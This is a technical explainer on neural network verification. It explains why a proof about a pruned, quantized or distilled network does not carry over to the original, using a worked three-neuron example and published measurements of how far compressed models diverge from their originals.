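# Pruned and distilled networks versus sound abstractions in neural network verification

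## Verification, compression and abstraction: the basic terms

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried, and the set is usually infinite. The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the size of the network, so people often turn to a smaller network derived from the original by compression or abstraction. Compression (pruning, quantization or distillation) shrinks a network while keeping it accurate on data, and engineers already use it to fit models onto phones and embedded processors. Abstraction, which comes from software and hardware verification, shrinks a network so that anything proved about the small version also holds for the large one.

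The original network, f, is the trained network before any reduction. A reduced network, g, is any smaller network derived from f, with or without a guarantee linking the two.

### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network, short for rectified linear unit, that function is max(0, z): positive values pass through and negative ones become zero. Layer k computes

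h_k = max(0, W_k h_(k−1) + b_k),

where h_0 is the input x, and training sets the weights W_k and biases b_k. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest. Because max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, f as a whole is piecewise linear, and exact verification depends on that.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs P and a condition Q on outputs. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, write it as the question whether

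for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Researchers check robustness more often than any other property. In a robustness query, P contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most some small ε, and Q requires the correct class to score highest. Queries about controllers concern different properties. For example, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) mentions a collision-avoidance network that should turn an aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

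An input in P whose output violates Q is a counterexample. Verifiers search for counterexamples, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means that one exists, and "UNSAT" means that none does and the property holds. Some papers reverse the meaning of Q. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for the outputs to be avoided. Readers need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret a guarantee it claims.

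### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier settles every query, given enough time. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete, and answer "unknown" when their analysis is too coarse. Adversarial attacks search for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging an input towards a wrong answer. They are neither sound nor complete. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that a failed search does not imply that the property holds.

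Soundness is also a claim about an algorithm, and programs can implement their algorithms incorrectly. The same survey found that few or none of the tools entered between 2020 and 2022 accounted for floating-point rounding, so a proof that is correct over the real numbers could be wrong for the network as it runs on a chip. There has been some progress since; the developers of PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. Ordinary bugs also remain, so how far a proof can be trusted depends partly on which tool produced it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 3,164 solved queries and one incorrect result for the winning tool. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, solved 2,637 queries and had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked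 a valid counterexample.

### Interval bounds and stable neurons

Interval bound propagation is the sound method that requires the least computation. It passes a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input, and computes a lower and an upper bound at every neuron.

One of Albarghouthi's examples has a neuron with the weighted sum z = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. The smallest value is 2·0 + 2 = 2 and the largest is 2·1 + 3 = 5, so z lies in [2, 5] and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. (A negative weight swaps the two ends, so −2x₁ ranges over [−2, 0].) If we add a bias of −6 to this neuron, the range becomes [−4, −1], and the ReLU outputs zero for every input in the set. With a bias of −3, the range is [−1, 2] and the output lies in [0, 2].

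A neuron is stable over P if its weighted sum keeps one sign throughout P. With no bias, the example neuron is stable and always active, so a verifier can drop the ReLU and treat the neuron as a linear function. With a bias of −6, it is stable and always off, so a verifier can replace it with the constant 0. With a bias of −3, it is unstable because its weighted sum is positive for some inputs in P and negative for others, and no single linear formula covers them all. Stability depends on P as well as on the weights. Restricting x₁ to [0.5, 1] shrinks the range under the −3 bias to [0, 2], which makes the neuron stable.

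Interval bounds are sound but often loose. Suppose one neuron outputs x, another outputs −x, and a third adds them. The true sum is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it ignores the relation between the two outputs. This looseness tends to grow from layer to layer. A query may therefore hold even if interval bounds fail to prove it, and a neuron that looks unstable under these bounds may be stable. Stronger methods track some of the relations between neurons but require more computation.

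### Why size costs so much

Complete verifiers handle an unstable neuron by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's weighted sum is at least zero and one where it is negative. Once a case is fixed for every unstable neuron, the whole network is linear and the problem is easy to solve. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k combinations of cases, so a network with only 300 ReLU neurons could in principle have 2^300. Branch-and-bound methods compute bounds after each split and discard whole groups of combinations at once, but their running time still grows exponentially with the depth of splitting they need.

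In its satisfiability form (does P contain a counterexample?), the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case, and one that did would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none so far. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original NP-completeness proof and identifies the number of ReLU neurons as the parameter that makes the problem hard. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem stays NP-hard even with one layer and one output.

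Neuron count is only a rough guide to how hard a particular query is, though. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool proved all 18 queries about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those queries vary a single pixel, which presumably leaves most neurons stable. ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the same competition, rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to verify. A smaller network is easier to verify mostly to the extent that it has fewer unstable neurons over the given P.

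### Compression

Compression aims at accuracy under a size budget. In its general form the task is to choose g so as to minimise

(1/n) Σ loss(g(x_i), y_i), subject to size(g) ≤ B,

where the pairs (x_i, y_i) are n labelled examples and B is the budget. The methods differ mainly in what they count as size.

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, typically those whose removal seems to reduce accuracy least. A budget limits the number of nonzero weights. A neuron stays in the network unless pruning happens to remove all its connections.

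Neuron pruning deletes neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights. Its budget limits the number of neurons, or the number of channels in convolutional networks.

Fine-tuning usually follows either kind of pruning. It trains the remaining weights further on the same loss, with the deleted parts held at zero, to recover lost accuracy. This changes the values of the weights that pruning kept.

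Quantization keeps all of a network's neurons but stores the weights, and often the neurons' outputs, in fewer bits to stay within a bit budget. In a toy network from Li and Li, a weight of 1.24 becomes 1.2 and one of −2.35 becomes −2.4.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to imitate the outputs of f (the teacher). The objective replaces or supplements the labels y_i with the teacher's outputs f(x_i), so it minimises the average mismatch between student and teacher on the training inputs. The student's architecture, chosen in advance, sets the size budget. Unlike the neurons of a pruned network, the student's neurons do not come from f.

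Only neuron pruning and distillation reliably reduce the number of ReLU neurons. All of these methods count as lossy compression, meaning that the reduced network is judged by its accuracy on data and has no proved relation to f. Their objectives average over n examples, while a verification query covers every x in P.

### Abstraction

An abstract network g is a reduced network whose possible outputs contain the original network f's output for every input in the set P. Elboher and colleagues write this requirement as f(x) ∈ g(x) for all x in P. To meet it, g(x) is often a range of values rather than a single value like f(x). If everything in g(x) satisfies Q, then so does f(x), so a proof that g satisfies Q on P also holds for f.

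A property that holds on the original network can still fail on the abstract one. In an example from *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), the original outputs 3 on some input, the abstract network outputs 5, and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 4. The verifier returns that input as a counterexample, but it is spurious because it violates the property only on the abstract network. Refinement then makes the abstract network more precise, and usually larger, before the verifier tries again.

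Under the definition, g need not predict well. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) uses a one-sided version of containment, in which the abstract network's output is never below the original's. On one input, the original outputs −6 and the abstract network outputs 6, which falls to 1 after a refinement step. Either abstract network would be useless as a predictor, since even the sign is wrong. But a proof that either one stays below 10 on all of P also proves that the original does. By contrast, a pruned network may agree with f on every test image, but a proof about it establishes nothing about f unless someone separately bounds the difference between their outputs, which is itself a hard verification problem.

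Readers cannot tell which case applies from the word "abstraction" in a title. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose outputs are close on a dataset. Merging alone does not bound the error it introduces on inputs outside the dataset, so any guarantee has to come from a further analysis of that error.

### Benchmarks and verifiers

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, each with 784 greyscale pixels. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 input values per photograph.

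All three were still in use at VNN-COMP 2026. Some ACAS Xu queries originally took days or never finished, but Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Networks of that size no longer need reducing, so a speed-up on ACAS Xu in an older paper tells us more about the method than about whether reduction is still needed. There is more room for improvement on the image networks, where the best tools settled 84% of 180 queries under a short time limit. Those queries were about fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers.

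Four verifiers come up repeatedly.

| Verifier | Developed at | Method | Competition record |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and others | Linear bounds on each neuron, with branch and bound on graphics processors | First in 2021 and 2022, and from 2024 to 2026 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | Encloses the output set in zonotopes, slanted boxes that record how neurons vary together; can also build abstract networks | Seventh in 2024, fourth in 2025, sixth in 2026 |
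| Marabou | Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford | Constraint solving; complete | Third in 2024; no entry in 2025 or 2026 |
| ERAN | ETH Zurich | Abstract interpretation, which pushes sets of values through the network; complete and incomplete modes | Entered in 2020 and 2021; no entry in 2022 or from 2024 to 2026 |

α,β-CROWN and CORA are current in 2026. Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, as *Marabou 2.0* (2024) recounts. It placed third in the ranking of Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and is missing from the field that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. Researchers still build on it, partly because it can output a proof that an independent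 program can check; Elboher and colleagues pair it with CORA for that reason. ERAN now matters mainly as the tool behind older results. The runner-up in 2026 was a newcomer, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

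## Why a proof about a pruned or distilled network does not cover the original

People usually verify a reduced network because the verifier failed on the original. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) checked ten safety properties of DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Their verifier, Neurify, ran for more than five hours per property and returned "unknown" for all ten. They then distilled DAVE-2 into a network with fewer layers, and Neurify proved all ten properties of that network in about 41 minutes each. DAVE-2 may also have these properties, but the experiment doesn't prove that it does, and Shriver and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They write that their method does not guarantee functional equivalence, and they intend developers to deploy the smaller network instead of the original.

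### The missing premise

The mistaken inference runs "g satisfies the property, g comes from f, so f satisfies the property". In the notation of verification queries:

1. For all x in P: Q(g(x)).
2. g is a pruned or distilled version of f.
3. Therefore, for all x in P: Q(f(x)).

Line 2 concerns the history of g. It puts no limit on f(x) at any particular x, so line 3 does not follow, however accurate g is. The inference becomes valid if we replace line 2 with a relation between the two networks:

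for all x in P: Q(g(x)) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

This has to be proved for every x in P. In practice, people prove something stronger and easier to handle, for example that f(x) always lies in the range g(x), as with an abstract network, or that f(x) and g(x) never differ by more than some amount τ.

Elboher and colleagues turn this into a proof rule with two premises: the property holds on the reduced network, and if it holds there, it holds on the original. As they point out, the rule is just modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B). They spell it out because the two premises need separate proofs. Marabou already provides the first, and they contribute a way to produce the second.

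*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a transfer theorem for pruned classifiers. Suppose every output of the pruned network g is within τ of the corresponding output of the original network f throughout P. If g scores the correct class more than 2τ above every other class throughout P, then f is also robust on P. The margin must exceed 2τ because f may score the correct class τ lower than g does and another class τ higher. The theorem takes τ as given, so it has to be calculated separately.

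Proving that the smaller network is close enough to the original for a proof to carry over can be as hard as verifying the original directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of equivalence that could justify carrying the proof over. ε-equivalence requires the networks' outputs to differ by at most ε on every input in the set, and Top-1 equivalence requires the networks to choose the same class on every input. Proving either one for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, which puts it in the same worst-case complexity class as proving a property of the original network directly. Particular pairs of networks may be much easier, especially if their weights are similar.

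### A worked example with three neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the inference fails. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.8)

f = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 5h₃.

Pruning h₃ gives g = h₁ − 0.5h₂. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 2.5.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | g | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
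| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.95, 0.95) | 1.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Interval bounds are enough to prove that the property holds for g. Since h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], g lies in [−0.5, 2]. The maximum of 2 occurs at (1, 1). But f(1, 1) = 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3, so the property does not hold for f.

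By the usual measures, g is still an excellent copy of f. The difference between the networks is 5h₃, which is zero unless x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.8. The inputs above that threshold form a triangle at the corner (1, 1) of the unit square, with two sides of length 0.2 and an area of 0.02, so f and g agree exactly on 98% of uniformly drawn inputs. Inside the triangle, the difference rises linearly from 0 along the long side to 1.0 at that corner, so it averages one third there. Over the whole square, the average difference is 0.02 / 3, or about 0.0067.

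The inputs on which f breaks the limit take up a still smaller area. Write u = 1 − x₁ and v = 1 − x₂ for the distances from the corner. Inside the triangle,

f = 3 − 6(u + v) − 0.5 max(0, v − u).

Where u ≥ v, the last term is zero, and f exceeds 2.5 when u + v < 1/12. That region has area 1/576. Where v > u, the condition becomes 5.5u + 6.5v < 0.5, and the region is a triangle of area 1/2 × 1/13 × 1/24 = 1/624. The two areas add up to about 0.0033, so f violates the property on about 0.33% of inputs.

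Two methods covered later repair this example. One keeps an interval in place of the deleted neuron, and the other bounds the difference between f and g. Here the difference is at most 1.0, so g ≤ 2 implies only that f ≤ 3, which is true.

### Why test accuracy cannot supply the premise

A test set of 100 uniformly drawn inputs would miss every violation by f about 72% of the time. A larger test set would help here, but no fixed size is enough in general. If we move the threshold in h₃ from 1.8 to 2 − δ and change its weight from 5 to 1/δ, f(1, 1) is still 3 and g(1, 1) is still 2, but the triangle shrinks to an area of δ²/2. With δ = 0.002, a test set of 10,000 random inputs has a 98% chance of containing no point from the triangle. The two networks would then have identical test results but still differ by 1.0 at the corner. High agreement on a sample does not bound the worst-case difference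 unless something else limits how sharply the networks' outputs can change.

Image classifiers leave far more room for this. A typical MNIST robustness query lets each of 784 pixels move by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If pixels take 256 grey levels, each has at least 26 allowed values, so the query covers more than 10^1,100 images. Only one of these images, the unperturbed one, is in the test set. Equally accurate networks can also disagree on the test images themselves. Two classifiers that are each right 98% of the time can disagree on up to 4% of the test set if they make their mistakes on different images.

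Pruning also tends to cause this kind of error, because many criteria delete the neurons they estimate to matter least on the available data. In the example, h₁ contributes 1.0 to the output on average, h₂ 0.083 in absolute terms and h₃ 0.0067. A criterion based on average contribution therefore deletes h₃, the only neuron responsible for the violation. Fine-tuning would then correct little, because the loss it lowers is also an average and is already close to zero. Some evidence suggests that real networks behave similarly. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* links pruning to worse predictions on rare inputs, and Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, report a pruned network that lost under one percentage point of accuracy but over a third of its measured robustness to attack.

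A different criterion, which deletes the neuron with the smallest outgoing weight, would keep h₃, whose weight is 5, and remove h₂, whose weight is −0.5, leaving h₁ + 5h₃. Since h₂ is never negative, dropping −0.5h₂ can only raise the output or leave it unchanged. The reduced network is therefore never below f on any input, and any upper limit proved for it also holds for f. This conclusion depends on the signs of h₂ and its weight, which the pruning criterion does not check, so the same criterion could remove a neuron even when no such argument holds.

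Some compression methods come with theorems, such as the one in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (2021) for networks with a single hidden layer. It bounds the pruned network's expected squared error on fresh data in terms of the original's error plus a term for the approximation. This bound applies to the average over a data distribution. In the three-neuron example, the expected squared difference between f and g is only 0.0033, but the property still fails.

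### Distillation removes the common structure

The arithmetic above was easy because h₁ and h₂ are the same in both networks and cancel, leaving f − g = 5h₃. After fine-tuning they would no longer cancel exactly, but each surviving neuron would still have a counterpart in f, and one could bound the difference between the two. Teuber and colleagues use this kind of similarity to propagate bounds on the difference through two networks of equal depth, layer by layer.

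A distilled student's neurons have no guaranteed counterparts in the teacher. Shriver and colleagues derive the student's architecture from the teacher's by dropping or shrinking layers, but the student starts untrained and learns its own weights, so a neuron in its second layer need not compute anything that a neuron in the teacher computes. The student may not have neurons at all. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) distils neural networks into networks of two-input logic operators, and describes earlier work whose students were decision trees.

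Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, call distillation an "implicit" abstraction for this reason. They study BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, and two versions of its distilled student TinyBERT, the smaller of which has 14.5 million. They compare the models' outputs because they have no mapping between the internals. For each training example, they take the difference between the student's confidence in its answer and the teacher's, and they count confidence as preserved if the root mean square of these differences is at most 0.05. The students initially met this standard on three of six language tasks, and Vengertsev and Sherman had to retune the training to meet it on the other three.

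Meeting this standard still falls far short of establishing the missing premise. One task, labelling sentences as positive or negative, has 67,349 training examples. With two classes, the confidence in the chosen class lies between 0.5 and 1, so two models that choose the same class can differ by at most 0.5. A root mean square difference of 0.05 allows 673 sentences to have that maximum difference. The measure covers only training examples, and it presumably skips the worst disagreements, because the difference is undefined where the models choose different classes.

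A suitable premise exists for distillation. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) calls a student a faithful imitator around an input if its outputs stay within δ of the teacher's for every input in a surrounding ball. The two networks need not share neurons, but the bound must be proved over the whole ball. Such proofs are possible for fairly large teachers. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) reports verifying a student of 66,947 parameters against a teacher of 4.2 million, with an error bound of 0.6, in a run that took 89 hours. Whether 0.6 is tight enough depends on how much margin for error the property leaves.

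### A proof about the original does not cover the reduced network

The inference also fails in the opposite direction, because a property can fail for the pruned network g and still hold for the original f. Suppose f controls an alarm, and its output must be at least 2.5 whenever both inputs are at least 0.98. On this square of inputs, f increases in both inputs, so its minimum is f(0.98, 0.98) = 1.96 + 5 × 0.16 = 2.76, and the property holds. The property fails for g at every input in the square, because g never exceeds 2.

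This direction matters to anyone who validates a network and later compresses it for the target hardware. Teuber and colleagues start from this situation, in which a validated network is pruned and retrained before deployment. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in a report with the company Daedalean that optimization after training can significantly change a model's behaviour. Lamb and colleagues give an example using an MNIST digit. A teacher network trained for robustness and its student both classify the image as a 3. After a change of at most 0.1 per pixel, the teacher still classifies it as a 3, but the student classifies it as an 8.

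Li and Li found that parts of a proof about the original network often remained valid after quantization, and somewhat less reliably after pruning. But a verifier has to check each part again on the compressed network before using it.

### Replaying counterexamples on the original

A counterexample to g may not be a counterexample to f. In the alarm example, the input (1, 1) violates the property on g, which outputs 2, but satisfies it on f, which outputs 3. We can check this with one evaluation of f. If x lies in P and f(x) violates Q, then f has the fault, regardless of how f and g are related.

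As Elboher and colleagues note, it is much easier to confirm a counterexample to a verification query than to confirm that none exists. Running the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it, while a proof that none exists may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Abstraction methods use the same quick check to recognise spurious counterexamples.

A pruned or distilled network can therefore legitimately be used to help find faults in the original. For the property "the output is at most 1.5", a verifier running on g might return the counterexample (0.8, 0.8), where g = 1.6. Since h₃ is zero there, f = 1.6 as well and the fault is real. It can also help to evaluate f at inputs that are bad for g but don't violate the property being checked. No input takes g above 2.5, but g is largest at (1, 1), and evaluating f there exposes the violation that the proof about g missed. That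 was partly luck, since the worst inputs of two networks need not coincide. Even if every input tried on f is harmless, f may still have faults that g lacks.

A counterexample can be replayed on f only if it is an actual input in a form that f accepts. Shriver and colleagues also reduced DroNet, a network that steers a drone, and shrank its input from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10 so that one verifier could finish. A 100-pixel counterexample corresponds to many possible 40,000-pixel images, so someone has to choose an enlargement and check that it lies in the original input set. A proof about that student covers only the small images. In another experiment, the verifier ERAN returned "false" for 12 of 20 DroNet properties. For the properties about steering angle, that answer meant the computed output bounds did not fit inside the allowed range. Loose bounds can cause this even when the property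 holds, and they don't provide an input to replay.

### What an author may claim after verifying only the reduced network

If the product will run g, the author can make the claim that matters, which is that g satisfies Q for every input in P. The claim should identify the exact saved weights, since further fine-tuning produces a different network. Guidotti and colleagues take this approach, treating the pruned network as the end product.

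If f will run in the product, an honest report would read more like this: "We proved the property for a pruned version of the network. The two versions agreed on 98% of test inputs. We have not verified the deployed network." The report can also list any faults that replay confirmed on f. Phrases such as "we verified the network using a compressed model" wrongly suggest that there is a proof about f. The 98% is also not a degree of confidence in the property, since in the three-neuron example the agreement is 98% and the property is false.

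An author can also state the missing premise as a condition. If f and g differ by at most 0.5 everywhere in P, then the proof that g never exceeds 2 implies that f never exceeds 2.5. This conditional is correct, and it identifies exactly what remains to be proved. In this case the condition is false, because the two networks differ by 1.0 at (1, 1).

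## How far compressed networks depart from their originals in practice

The three-neuron example is artificial, and compressed networks in ordinary use might stay closer to their originals. Researchers have measured how close they stay for image classifiers, language models and an aircraft controller. The results are easy to misread because "the compressed network behaves the same" can refer to any of three quantities.

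### Accuracy, disagreement and worst-case difference

The change in accuracy is the share of test inputs that g gets right minus the share that f gets right. Disagreement is the share of test inputs on which the two give different answers:

(1/n) × the number of i with class(f(x_i)) ≠ class(g(x_i)).

The worst-case difference is the maximum of |f(x) − g(x)| over every x in the input set P.

A change in accuracy gives a lower bound on disagreement. If accuracy falls by three points, at least 3% of the answers have changed. It doesn't give a useful upper bound, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones cancel. Two networks can also agree often without one imitating the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that two unrelated networks with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs.

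Testing gives only a lower bound on the worst-case difference. If the largest difference among a million test inputs is 0.28, the worst case over P is at least 0.28, and more tests can only raise that bound.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three 16-bit language models that choose among fixed options with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, or about 55 decisions. The chosen option changed on 0.81% to 1.08% of decisions, or about 2,500 to 3,300. The largest change in probability on any one decision was between 0.17 and 0.28, depending on the model, which is only a lower bound on the worst case.

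A smaller control experiment tested the largest of the three models on 1,200 decisions. Running the 16-bit weights in different software changed 0.83% of the answers, the same share as going from 16 bits to 8 within the same software. A guarantee about "the original network" therefore has to specify the software as well as the weights.

### Pruned image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked at which images pruning affects. They trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning, removing the smallest weights as training went on. For every test image, they compared the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks with that of 30 unpruned ones. These are their results for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 test images:

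| Network | Accuracy | Images whose most common prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 (3.6%) |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 (4.4%) |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 (6.1%) |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 (10.3%) |
| Quantized to 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 2,019 (4.0%) |
| Quantized to 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 2,093 (4.2%) |

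The prediction changed for 2,019 images even after rounding to 16 bits, which should change almost nothing. Much of the change under light compression is therefore probably variation between training runs, on images where the 30 networks were already split. The count at 90% pruning is well above 2,019. Taking the most common of 30 predictions also smooths out differences between individual networks, so a single pruned network may well disagree with a single unpruned one on more images than the table counts.

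The affected images are unusual, and the unpruned network classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning also affected classes unevenly. With 90% of weights removed, 637 of the 1,000 classes did significantly better or worse than the overall drop in accuracy would predict. These differences matter for verification because safety properties often concern rare situations.

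The pruned networks in that study had no particular parent. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeatedly pruned and retrained one trained network, which is closer to what an engineer would do. They then tested whether the pruned network resembled its parent more than a separately trained network did. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the 10% of pixels that mattered most to one network and checked whether another could classify the image from those pixels alone. They also compared the networks' predictions under random noise. Pruned networks were closer to their parents on both tests, so a common origin is some evidence of similar behaviour.

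Although the pruned networks resembled their originals, they were not equally reliable. Liebenwein and colleagues define a network's prune potential as the largest share of its weights that can be removed without losing performance on a given task. It can be very high on clean test images. They cite earlier work that removed 89% of the weights of ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, without reducing its CIFAR-10 accuracy. The prune potential was significantly lower when the images contained noise, blur or changes of weather and contrast, and the size of the drop varied unpredictably from task to task. Retraining on corrupted images recovered part of the loss. They advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts in the data may occur after deployment.

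A robustness query covers perturbed images, so a pruning level chosen using clean images is a poor guide to the query's answer. Earlier studies disagree on how pruning affects adversarial robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues list two that found robustness unchanged or better after pruning and three that found it worse.

### Distilled students

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely student networks copy their teachers, often giving both the same architecture so that an exact copy was possible in principle. With a small network on MNIST and many extra images, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, a 20-layer student agreed with its 20-layer teacher on only 77%. When a single 56-layer network learned from an ensemble of five, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

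Even these figures overstate how much distillation makes a student match its teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different, independently trained teacher, and those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement arose because student and teacher both gave the correct answer.

They considered three explanations:

- **Capacity.** The student may be too small to represent the teacher's function. This cannot be the main cause, because agreement was low even between identical architectures.
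- **Data.** The student may have seen too few of the teacher's answers. More images and heavier augmentation helped, but only by a few points.
- **Optimization.** Training may fail to find weights that match the teacher, even on the images used for distillation.

The evidence favours optimization as the explanation for the mismatch. The 20-layer student matched its teacher on 79% of the images it was trained on after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues also started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, training settled on a different solution with low agreement, but at three eighths, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A smaller student can't start that close to its teacher because it can't hold all the teacher's weights.

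*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later varied the dataset and its size, but agreement between students and their teachers always fell short of 100%. Students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation in those experiments. But in distilled language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found in experiments on images, audio and text that where transfer was substantial, it leaned towards the teacher's mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's retained score should no longer be the default evidence of success.

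### Language models: answers that flip

A compressed language model can keep nearly the same benchmark score while changing many of its answers. An unchanged score is nonetheless the standard evidence that compression is harmless. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with copies made by six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which kept 8-bit weights, had a negligible number of flips. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the count by a further 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tasks.

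Pruning had the same effect. As Dutta and colleagues used Wanda, a common pruning method, to remove more weights from a 13-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MMLU (a set of four-option exam questions) barely changed, but flips rose steadily.

Gains and losses cancel surprisingly well, given that a wrong answer can change to any of three other options and only one of them is correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, which reverses the order of the two options only if the margin is small. Margins are smaller on questions the model gets wrong. For a 70-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 on correct answers and 0.43 on incorrect ones, and one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

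Suppose a model with those rates of change gets half its questions right. Compression turns 2.5% of all answers from right to wrong and changes another 6.6% that were already wrong. If 38% of those changed wrong answers become correct, slightly more than the one in three expected by chance, accuracy stays the same.

Small models can change much more when compressed. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on four-option questions. Its 8-bit copy answered 5.0% of the questions differently from the 16-bit original. A copy at about 6.25 bits answered 15.8% differently from the 8-bit copy, although the two scored almost the same, at 49.8% and 49.5%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes that evaluators report the overlap between the questions two copies get right, since equal accuracy can hide such changes.

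The broadest measurement so far is by Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. It covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, including copies made with three pruning methods. Felicio fed each copy and its original the same text and counted the positions where the most probable next token changed. That share closely followed the average total variation between the two models. At one position, total variation is

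½ Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|,

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to token v. The ratio of changed tokens to total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 thus means that about one token choice in 20 changes.

Compression reports more often give the KL divergence, another average distance between p and q. Felicio found that the share of changed tokens grows roughly as the square root of this divergence, with a coefficient between 0.13 and 0.57 depending on the model and the text. Most pruned copies had a divergence above 0.1. A divergence of 0.1 corresponds to changes in roughly 4% to 18% of tokens under the fitted relation.

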